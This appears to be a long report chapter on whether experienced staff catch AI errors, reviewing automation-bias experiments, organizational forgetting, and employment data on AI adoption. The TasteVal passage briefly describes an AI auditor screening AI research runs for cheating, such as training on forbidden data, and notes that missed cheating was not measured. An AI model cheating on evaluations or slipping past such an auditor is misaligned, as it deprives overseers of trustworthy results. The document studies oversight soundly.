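For each additional veteran teacher a school had in a grade beforehand, an additional 0.08 experienced teachers left, and the average experience of that grade's teachers fell by 0.41 years. Reading scores rose by about 0.01 standard deviations. Mathematics scores rose by 0.003 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate rules out a fall of more than 0.0035.

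This was a surprise because studies of individual teachers had typically found that a beginner's pupils score 0.10 to 0.18 standard deviations lower than an experienced teacher's. In a grade with three mathematics teachers, replacing one veteran with a beginner should therefore lower the average score by 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. But Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim calculated that scores rose by about 0.01 in mathematics and 0.04 in reading for each teacher who left. They warn that these per-teacher estimates are rough because the offer changed the schools in several ways at once.

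They also looked for signs that schools had compensated for the losses. Class sizes barely changed, and schools did not steer new teachers away from the tested grades. Some mid-career teachers moved into those grades, but more often in schools that had few veterans to lose. The researchers had no budget figures for individual schools, so they could test only indirectly whether extra spending had helped. They found no sign that it had.

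Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim suspect that the teachers who accepted the offer were less effective than those who replaced them or those who stayed. They could not check this because they had no measure of how well individual teachers taught. It is plausible, though, because the people who accepted the offers studied at Cornell and the University of California also tended to be lower paid or less productive than their peers. If they are right, the Illinois result is evidence against adverse selection but little evidence about the value of experience in general.

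Alternatively, late-career experience may add little in teaching. Bartel and colleagues contrast the nurses they studied, whose value on a ward was still rising after seven years, with teachers, who in several studies stopped improving after one or two. If so, a teacher with 27 years' experience may be no better than one with five. The replacements' own experience may also have mattered. Schools with poorer pupils were less likely to replace departing teachers with complete beginners, and their reading scores appeared to rise the most, although the difference between schools was not statistically significant.

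A third explanation is the nature of the work. Third-grade teachers in different towns cover much the same material, usually alone with a class and with a textbook to follow. The job requires mostly general skill, which a school can hire, unlike knowledge of the broker's clause.

Finally, test scores may have missed some of the harm. A school could have lost the person who recognized signs of abuse at home, or who knew how to handle a particular family, without its scores falling. The comparison also could not detect damage that affected all schools equally, such as a statewide shortage of people to train new teachers. Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim repeated the analysis for whole school districts and still found no fall in scores, so the offer probably did not just move good teachers from one local school to another.

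Even with these limits, the study is strong evidence against the general claim that an organization does worse work when many long-serving people leave. It is the only one of these natural experiments in which people chose to accept an employer's offer, as they would in a workforce reduction. It is weaker evidence about rare errors, because average test scores reflect ordinary lessons.

### How quickly an organization forgets

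Manufacturers have long known that each new aircraft costs less to build as a factory gains experience, a pattern called the learning curve. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found that data on aircraft production fit a model in which this experience also wears away, but not the simplest model, in which it only accumulates. The loss of experience is called *organizational forgetting*.

Let *E*<sub>t</sub> be the factory's stock of experience at the end of a month, measured in aircraft. Let *q*<sub>t</sub> be the number of aircraft it built that month, and *δ* the fraction of the previous month's stock that it retained:

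*E*<sub>t</sub> = *δE*<sub>t−1</sub> + *q*<sub>t</sub>

Benkard estimated a loss of roughly 4 percent a month for the Lockheed L-1011 airliner, which makes *δ* about 0.96. A factory that starts the year with a stock of 100 and builds nothing has 96 left after one month and 92 after two. After twelve months it has 100 × 0.96<sup>12</sup>, or about 61. If it builds two aircraft a month, it ends the year with about 81, compared with 124 under the simple learning curve. It has to build four a month to stay at 100.

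The effect on cost depends on how steep the learning curve is. If doubling the stock of experience reduces the labour needed for each aircraft by 20 percent, a fall in that stock from 100 to 61 raises the labour needed by about 17 percent.

Experience can disappear because people leave or because those who stay forget tasks they seldom perform, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. Researchers who studied American cargo ships built during the Second World War found evidence of forgetting, but hiring and firing did not explain changes in the shipyards' productivity. A high rate of forgetting therefore doesn't prove that departures caused it.

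Automation could lower both *δ* and *q*. When the claims handler leaves, she takes her experience with her, so *δ* drops for that month. If the AI system then reads most of the files, her former colleagues gain less new experience, so *q* falls too, and they may lose skills they no longer use. The department could end up with much less knowledge than one would expect from its headcount.

But not all old experience would still be useful. Benkard found that only some of what a firm had learned from one generation of an aircraft carried over to the next. Once software fills in the forms, a handler's speed at that task matters little, but her memory of the slow-leak clause matters more because the software does not have that information.

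### When colleagues lose the person they asked

An *advice network* is the pattern of who asks whom for help at work. In a hypothetical team of ten, nine people take their difficult questions to one veteran, and six pairs of those nine also consult each other, which makes fifteen links. If the veteran leaves, the team loses 10 percent of its people but 60 percent of its links. If someone who consults only the veteran and one other colleague leaves, the team loses 13 percent of its links.

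Fisher and White argued in 2000 that downsizing can harm organizational learning more than the number of departures suggests, because each departure breaks several relationships. Shah's study of layoff survivors, published the same year, found that their reactions depended on whom they had lost. Losing friends affected them badly, but losing colleagues in similar positions could be welcome, perhaps because it left more opportunities for those who remained. Survivors may therefore be content with a layoff that removed the people who could have checked their work.

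Some networks seem to recover quickly. Bartel and colleagues found no sign of further disruption on a ward in the month after a nurse left or joined, whereas the scientists' collaborators never made up their loss. Nurses use most of their knowledge of a ward every day, so a newcomer soon learns what to ask and whom. An old insurance clause comes up only a few times a year, and a handler who has never heard of it won't know to ask about it.

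### Which of these jobs resemble checking AI output

Someone who checks an AI system's output looks through many cases to find the few with problems. How much an organization loses when that person leaves depends on whether a replacement could quickly learn what to look for, and on whether anyone else would catch what the replacement misses.

| Work | What happened | Resemblance to checking AI output |
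|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home care | Deaths rose sharply when there were fewer nurses | Close: staff watch for rare signs of trouble, with little backup |
| Hospital nursing | Stays were slightly longer with less experience on the ward; with fewer nurses, readmissions rose but deaths did not | Close, but doctors provide a second check |
| Tire building | Defects peaked during conflict between workers and management | Partial: faults stay hidden for years, but workers make the product themselves |
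| Jobs in small German firms | Employers paid more to keep the remaining staff | Unclear: the jobs vary and the records contain no errors |
| Scientific research | Collaborators published 5 to 8 percent less | Weak: the work consists mainly of producing new ideas |
| School teaching | Test scores did not fall | Weak: the work is similar everywhere and regular tests measure the results |

The harm was greatest in nursing homes, where the job was to notice when something was wrong and few others were in a position to notice it. This pattern is only suggestive, because the evidence covers just six kinds of work and uses a different measure for nearly every one. The claims department resembles a nursing home because nobody routinely rechecks a file after a handler approves a refusal. If the insurer had auditors who rechecked a share of the refusals, the department would be more like a hospital.

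One could reasonably expect losing experienced people to have a larger effect where there is no second check than Bartel and colleagues found on hospital wards, but neither nursing study tests this.

Nurses also form their own judgement of a resident, while a claims handler checking an AI system's work starts from its recommendation. If experience does little to protect against automation bias, losing veterans would harm the insurer's error detection less than the nursing studies suggest.

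## Experiments on who notices AI errors

A claims handler who checks an AI system's work usually sees its recommendation before forming a view of the file, which is when automation bias can set in. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it among doctors who used decision-support software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine is hard even for skilled people. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave people with the hardest parts and the task of watching the machine. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they seldom use. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned the work by hand, but that their successors would not have done so.

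Researchers plant mistakes in an AI system's advice and count how often participants follow them to find out who notices errors. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, partly because hospitals hold many scans with a confirmed diagnosis. Legal memos and changes to programs seldom have one right answer, and few studies compare experts with novices in law, software review or ordinary office work. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, cites research on how often software developers accept AI suggestions, though acceptance rates don't show who caught the mistakes. In that research, experienced developers accepted more suggestions from AI agents than less experienced ones did, but fewer from autocompletion tools.

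### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Later work most often starts from the experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

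| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a department that looked only at everyday accuracy could not have told which radiologists were best or worst at noticing AI errors. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong on more than half of those mammograms. Some of their advantage may come from reading difficult images better with or without AI, but that makes no difference to an employer deciding whom to keep.

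Later experiments mostly found the same pattern, but they were small. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, where six breast radiologists read 200 examinations. The researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before giving their own, the two least experienced followed 25 of 60 altered ratings (41.7 percent), and the two most experienced followed 18 of 60 (30 percent).

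In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. In half of the scans, a commercial AI system had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The three inexperienced readers were certain that these spots were harmless in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI's marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both times. But the AI also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69 percent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

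In *AISIM*, a test of an AI tool that suggests diagnoses, people were much more likely to give the AI's diagnosis when they could see it, even if its top three suggestions were all wrong. Specialist radiologists did not differ significantly from general practitioners, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians, more than any of the three radiology experiments had. Ten measured whether experts acted on AI advice differently from other clinicians. In five, experts followed it less often, and in the other five there was no clear relationship. Two studies in the review reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. The review gives some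 support to the idea that experienced people catch more AI errors, but far less than the mammography table does.

A better display might help people notice AI errors as much as experience does. In Milan, the least experienced radiologists followed only 20 percent of the altered ratings when the system also showed a heatmap of the areas that had influenced its rating, a lower rate than that of the most experienced radiologists without heatmaps. Everyone saw the heatmaps in the final round, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But in three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

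These experiments mostly concern wrong suggestions that a person can inspect, and it may be harder to notice what a system has left out. Researchers at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine 60 mammography cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent to 39 percent. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they fixed their gaze slightly less often and for slightly less time on those cases. When the tool marked healthy tissue, they were better at clearing the case than without AI. The published results do not separate experienced readers from others. The results suggest that the insurer's handlers might reject an absurd recommendation but still miss a clause that the system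 never mentions.

### Whether there is anyone to ask

Inexperienced people can make up for what they don't know by asking someone who does. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors in a simulated ward set drug doses for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An AI system recommended a dose for each patient, and in two cases the dose was dangerously high or low. Doctors with at least five years in intensive care would have stopped 83 percent of the dangerous recommendations, and those with less experience 79 percent, a gap that could easily be chance.

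The junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70 percent of the time and the senior doctors 28 percent. If a request for senior help also counts as catching the error, the juniors caught 94 percent and the seniors 91 percent. But the juniors' figure assumes that a senior colleague is available and would spot the problem. In a department that has lost its senior doctors, it would fall back towards 79 percent. The experiment suggests that experienced staff can help catch errors even when they are no better at checking the AI themselves, because they answer questions from colleagues who are unsure. The dangerous doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made the doctors look more reliable than they would be with subtler errors.

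Noticing an error also does not help if the person feels unable to act on it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled by the legal risk to follow up anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it. A handler who suspects a refusal is wrong may feel similar pressure if managers ask staff to justify every disagreement with the system.

### When doubting the AI is a mistake

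Someone who rejects AI advice more often will catch more errors, even if they can't tell good advice from bad. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors would also have stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows that doubting an AI that is usually right can lead clinicians to make more errors. Clinicians first diagnosed ear images on their own and then saw the AI's diagnosis, which differed from theirs in 499 cases. Professors switched to the AI's answer in 66 percent of these cases and residents in about 80 to 84 percent. Clinicians who switched were right 96 percent of the time. Professors who rejected the AI's answer were right in only 11 of 26 cases, and junior residents in 8 of 48. Professors were therefore better than junior residents at judging when to reject the AI's answer, but they would still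 have been right more often if they had rejected it less.

Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the gullet, found experts more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing a correct AI suggestion. An employer that keeps sceptical veterans who catch AI errors may therefore also face delays and some new errors that the veterans make. Whether keeping them is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much worse its mistakes are than theirs.

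### What an experienced person knows

A long-serving claims handler may know about insurance, this particular insurer, and how the AI system tends to fail. Each kind of knowledge could help catch errors, but another employer would pay for only some of these kinds, so they could have different effects on who leaves.

The radiology experiments test subject expertise, which on balance helps people notice AI errors. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), which removed that expertise by using an invented disease, points the same way. It asked 105 doctors, averaging 13 years' experience, to treat 60 imaginary patients. An AI system labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. After each decision, the doctors saw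 whether the patient had recovered.

The doctors gave the drug to 89 percent of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the sensitive group and 51 for the rest, though the correct rating was 50 for both. Members of the public had made the same kind of mistake in an earlier version of the experiment. General medical experience evidently did little to help the doctors, who knew nothing about the disease that could contradict the label. Experience may help mainly by giving people their own reason to expect a different answer.

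Researchers have tested familiarity with AI less thoroughly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70 percent chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored 84.9 percent, while those whose advice had errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. If the second group also scored 84.9 percent on the three cases without planted errors, it averaged about 62 percent on the other three.

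The trial shows that doctors who have taken a course on AI can still be misled by its errors. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The few studies of AI knowledge that Jackson and colleagues found reported either no effect on performance or a harmful one. None of this research tests what a person learns from a year of watching one system fail. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, recommends that radiologists write a line each time they overrule the AI or it overrules them, so that after a year they know where it fails in their own department. Pesapane has not tested this advice.

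None of these experiments tested knowledge of a particular organization, which is what the claims handler had. The radiologists could read scans without knowing anything about the hospital, and the simulated ward was equally unfamiliar to everyone. There is good reason to think that knowing the organization should help people notice AI errors more than subject expertise does. A radiologist and an AI system look at the same image, so a confident suggestion can change what the radiologist sees. The handler knows of a clause that the system was never given and that isn't in the file. Catrinescu makes a related distinction between skills that an AI vendor can learn from many customers and facts about one firm's clients, old systems and past decisions, which it cannot.

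An insurer could test whether firm-specific knowledge helps people notice AI errors by planting some ordinary errors that any competent claims handler might spot and others that contradict only its own records. It would show both kinds to long-serving staff, experienced recruits from other insurers and novices. If the recruits caught as many ordinary errors as the long-serving staff but fewer of the firm-specific ones, the difference would measure what firm-specific knowledge adds. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that experienced people notice more AI errors is mostly about skills they could take to another employer.

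### How judgement fades with use of AI

Keeping the right people may not be enough if they stop using their judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 members of the public. Participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The researchers picked details that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

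In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question. People without AI withheld an answer 35 percent of the time, and people with it 1 percent. When a correct answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, those rates were 39 percent and 7 percent. Across the experiments without payment, people with AI answered correctly 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for people without it. Some people with AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

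The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about AI at work, because people who follow a system that is nearly always wrong are bound to give wrong answers. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying, since participants could have declined to answer at any time. But Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare this system with an AI that is usually right. People might withhold judgement even less with such an AI because they would trust it more, or they might learn where it is weak and doubt it only in those cases. The participants were also not professionals answering questions in their own field. The small payments improved their accuracy, which suggests that they could still use their judgement when they had a reason to.

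Skilled professionals may lose some ability as well as willingness. Catrinescu summarizes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Four centres had introduced an AI system that helps find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the system was introduced to 22.4 percent in the three months after.

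The study was observational, covered 1,443 procedures, and warns of selection bias. Catrinescu notes that it does not fully describe how some procedures came to be done without AI, so the patients examined without it may have differed before and after the system was introduced. Three months is also too short to tell whether the doctors had lost skill or had fallen into a habit that they would drop after learning of a missed growth. If the effect is real, veterans whose employer keeps them but has them work only with AI may come to catch fewer errors. The employer would then lose less when they left, because they would already have lost some of their skill.

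The effect on learners depends on how they use the tool. Catrinescu reports that Bastani and colleagues randomly gave some of nearly a thousand high-school students unrestricted access to an AI model for mathematics practice. Those students did 48 percent better than others while practising and 17 percent worse in a later exam without AI. A version that withheld solutions and prompted students to do their own working improved practice scores even more and did not lower exam scores. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing with AI improved more on a test the next day than people who practised without it, which suggests that people may learn from the AI's examples. So employers can probably train replacements for departing experts, provided the training makes them do some of the work themselves and the employer is still hiring juniors.

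### Why rare errors get through

Experiments need many errors to measure how often people notice them. In two of the mammography studies, about 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong by design, and in the Nottingham study the AI tool was wrong in nearly half of the cases. Most offices would soon stop using a system with error rates like these. Errors in the workplace are likely to be much rarer, which makes each one harder to catch.

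Part of the reason is how people search. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual attention at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people reading scans are more likely to miss a case of disease when the disease is rarer. When nearly every scan is clear, they come to expect the next one to be clear too. Someone who has approved two hundred correct AI recommendations in a row should be similarly prone to miss an error. Experience would not necessarily help, because most of the files an experienced reviewer has seen had nothing wrong with them.

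Checking also becomes hard to justify. If the AI is wrong in one file in 200 and a thorough check takes ten minutes, a handler who misses none of the errors still spends more than 33 hours for each one she finds. A manager who counts closed files will see most of that time as waste. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so difficult files are likely to get the least scrutiny relative to what they need.

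A more accurate system can leave customers better off even if staff check it less carefully. Suppose an old system is wrong in 5 percent of files and staff catch 60 percent of its errors, so two errors per hundred files reach customers. A new system is wrong in 1 percent of files, but staff trust it so much that they catch only 20 percent of its errors, so 0.8 errors per hundred files reach customers. Staff now stop 0.2 errors per hundred files instead of three, so the insurer also risks fewer additional errors when its best checker leaves. This is reassuring if errors are small and unrelated, but less so if the remaining ones are all alike, as the slow-leak refusals were.

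### Using AI to check AI

An insurer might not need people to catch these errors if a second AI system could do it. Human reviewers can lose focus after two hundred correct files, a problem software does not have, and AI has begun to match experts at some kinds of judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks. Each model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt at each task (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The efficiency of leading models on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

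If that trend continues, an argument for keeping experts because only they have good judgement may not hold for long. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. After each experiment, the model could see a score and try something else, whereas a claims department gets no such score when it refuses a claim.

The study also used an AI auditor, based on Opus 5.5, to search every run for cheating, such as training on forbidden data. The researchers manually confirmed each case it flagged. It flagged none of the final submissions from four leading models, including Opus 5.5. Manual confirmation removes false alarms, but finding out how much cheating the auditor missed would require rechecking a sample of the submissions it passed.

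AI reviewers have had mixed results elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to identify which participants had declined to answer, a task on which two human coders almost always agreed. They dropped the plan because both models were too unreliable. Newer models have since replaced both models and may do better.

Current models are still unreliable on some easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but they passed an average of 85.8 percent of the groups when passing required four correct answers out of four on every variant.

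The pattern of the failures matters more for checking than the averages do. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, was right 97.8 percent of the time on one try and gave at least one right answer in four tries on 97.9 percent of questions. Nearly all of its mistakes therefore recurred every time, so asking it again would have caught few of them. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of four variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong but made few mistakes on the other three. A second model from another company could easily approve the first one's error.

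People made different mistakes from the models. Individuals got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did. But the kinds of question that were hardest for people, such as logical deduction, tended to be easy for models, while models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people did well. This difference arose partly because the researchers wrote the questions to make models fail. About three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, so the results apply more to an insurer that works from photographs and scanned forms than to one whose files are all text.

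Checkers who make different mistakes can be more useful than checkers who make fewer, as in the earlier example of three reviewers. Suppose an AI system gets 20 of 1,000 files wrong. A second AI system also gets 20 wrong, but 15 of them are files the first system got wrong, so it catches only five of the first system's errors. A handler who works without seeing the first system's recommendations gets 10 percent of files wrong, independently of the system's mistakes. The handler would disagree with the system on about 18 of its 20 errors, and also on about 98 files it got right. Someone would then have to separate the real errors from the false alarms, and an AI system might be good at that.

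The handler catches 18 errors only by deciding before seeing the AI's answer. Human checkers influence each other too. In Britain's breast screening service, two people read each mammogram, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that they agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced. Having a person and an AI system judge a sample of files separately would avoid this influence, though it would mean doing that part of the work twice.

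A second AI system reading the same files as the first would not have caught the slow-leak refusals. It would have needed access to the archive that held the broker's clause, and it could then probably have applied the clause more reliably than any of the forty handlers. But someone first had to know that the archive mattered, and the person who did had just accepted a payout from the insurer to leave.

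## Employment records from organizations that adopt automation and AI

The claims handler who knew about the archive left because her employer offered buyouts soon after it bought an AI system. Employment records can show whether departures usually rise when an employer automates, and whether long-serving staff or newcomers are harmed more. They seldom show how good the people who left were at their jobs, let alone at noticing a machine's mistakes.

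### Earlier automation in the Netherlands and Germany

Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) found in *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* that Dutch workers became more likely to leave their employer after it automated. Dutch firms report what they spend each year on outside automation services, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. An earlier version of the study (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) counted a firm as automating in a year when this spending, relative to its other costs, was at least three times the firm's average for other years. Of 35,567 firms observed between 2000 and 2016, 10,422 had at least one such year. The researchers used the timing of these years to estimate how automation affected people who had worked at a firm for at least three years.

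Over the next five years, these workers lost about 9 percent of a year's earnings, mainly because they spent more days out of work. Some older workers retired early. The losses were larger for older people and at smaller firms. *Automatic Reaction*, a still earlier draft by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, also found larger losses among people with longer service, but far fewer displaced workers than studies of mass layoffs had. When firms invested in computers instead, their workers had no such losses.

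Lost earnings are a poor guide to who left, because someone who moves straight to another job may lose nothing. BenefitsPRO's *Higher skilled workers more likely to leave when firms automate* (2019), a trade-press report on a draft paper, suggests in its headline that people with good outside options left. It gives five-year departure figures of 8.5 percent for long-serving staff and 7.2 percent for recent hires, which probably count only the extra departures that automation caused, since ordinary turnover over five years is usually much higher. But the paper's 2020 version had no data on occupations and had education data for only a small, unrepresentative group of workers, which is a weak basis for saying that the most skilled people left. The published version reports that automation did more harm to workers with a middle level of education.

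In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) compared German regions whose industries made them more or less exposed to industrial robots. Robots displaced manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs offset the loss. People who already had jobs became more likely to stay with their employer, and the burden fell mostly on young people just starting work.

These two patterns create different risks for an employer. If automation pushes out long-serving staff, the employer loses people who know the old process. If it reduces hiring instead, those people stay, but fewer newcomers learn what they know.

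### Firms that bought an AI coding assistant

The best evidence so far on generative AI, which produces text and computer code, looks more like the German pattern. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms with 45 million employees, including 38 percent of American programmers. All the firms already managed their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In January 2023 GitHub began selling businesses GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about it.

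A simple comparison of firms that bought Copilot with firms that did not is misleading, because the buyers had hired unusually fast in 2021 and their hiring was already slowing sharply before Copilot went on sale. In that comparison, buyers' technical hiring fell by 10 percent relative to other firms after late 2022, but their total technical staff grew by nearly 7 percent.

Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of firms' regular contract reviews with GitHub. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff all have to approve new software, and a contract review already brings them together. Firms had scheduled these reviews before Copilot went on sale. A firm with a review in March 2023 could therefore buy Copilot more easily that spring than one with a review in October, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. Firms with early reviews tended to be larger, but allowing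 for different hiring trends by firm size barely changed the results.

A year after its review, a firm was 19.3 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review. It also hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. For most firms, the date made no difference to whether they had bought Copilot by then. If the whole fall in hiring came from the fifth or so whose decision did depend on the date, hiring at those firms must have fallen by much more than 7.6 percent. The calculation uses logarithms, in which a 7.6 percent fall is −0.079:

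−0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41

That is a fall of about 34 percent in monthly hiring. The study's main estimate, which applies the same method to quarterly figures, is a 29 percent fall, which would take a typical firm from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39.

The 29 percent estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. The 7.6 percent estimate is statistically significant, so the evidence that hiring fell is stronger than the evidence for how much it fell. Two checks support the view that Copilot was the cause. Contract reviews before 2023 had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after Copilot's launch had no effect on the hiring of accountants.

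Departures of existing technical staff were 2.9 percent higher a year after a review. That difference could easily be chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12 percent. But the count combines resignations with layoffs and doesn't measure ability, so it would be the same if a firm that used to lose five weak engineers a month now lost five excellent ones. Raymond and Dillon also point out that people already in work have fewer outside options when many firms slow their hiring. Some able engineers may have stayed because they couldn't find a better job.

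The fall in hiring was concentrated among junior workers whose jobs mostly involve writing code. Firms that bought Copilot because of a review hired about 40 percent fewer junior software engineers. Before the launch, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into the four kinds of job with the most coding, and the estimates imply that Copilot cut this share to 52 percent. The estimate for junior hiring in one of the four, quality assurance (software testing), was also negative but too imprecise to rely on by itself.

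Firms did not detectably reduce their hiring of experienced software engineers, but they became more selective. The experienced engineers they hired after a review had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a master's or doctorate. External hiring for these posts fell by about 13 percent, while internal hiring did not change significantly. Employers therefore probably did not think AI had made experience and knowledge of the firm redundant. Experienced engineers may also have had more work, because someone has to review and correct the assistant's code.

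One of the study's two authors works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The staffing figures come mainly from LinkedIn profiles, which cover large firms and technical workers best. The more serious limit is that the data end in June 2025, before these firms widely used coding agents, which carry out a whole task instead of suggesting the next few lines of code. Anthropic first offered its Claude Code agent on business plans in August 2025, and Cursor launched its version for large companies that October. An employer whose agents can do an experienced engineer's work might start cutting experienced staff, or might need more of them to check what the agents produce.

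### Junior and senior staff at other employers

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found a similar split in the résumés of about 65 million American workers. They classed a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 of some 281,000 firms had done by March 2025. Within six quarters from the start of 2023, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters than at other firms since 2015 and continued to do so. Junior employment fell because adopters hired fewer juniors. Juniors who already worked at adopters became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

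The firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study chose to adopt AI, and whatever led them to adopt it may also have affected employment. Raymond and Dillon avoid this problem by using contract dates. Hosseini and Lichtinger partly address it by comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes any influence that is equal across the firm. This comparison does not remove the effect of a hiring freeze, which hurts juniors most because firms can fill senior posts by promotion.

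Junior employment began to fall soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, probably before AI had taken over much of anyone's work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do later. If so, employers who expected too much of AI may start hiring juniors again.

The study's one clue about worker quality is that junior employment fell most among graduates of mid-ranking universities, and less among those from the most and the least prestigious ones. If prestige is a rough guide to ability, adopters were not simply avoiding the weakest candidates. They may have kept hiring both the strongest graduates and the cheapest.

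Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used more recent records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent from November 2022, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap had been 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

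Again, the cause was less hiring. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Employment of people over 40 tended to grow more where workers mainly use AI to help them with tasks than where they hand tasks over to it. Experienced workers also did better in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge.

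Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings early and descriptive, and do not claim that AI caused the pattern. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for that shrank the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from about 18 percentage points to 9. Young workers' employment had also diverged between occupations during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. The study classifies occupations, so it does not show whether a given employer had adopted AI.

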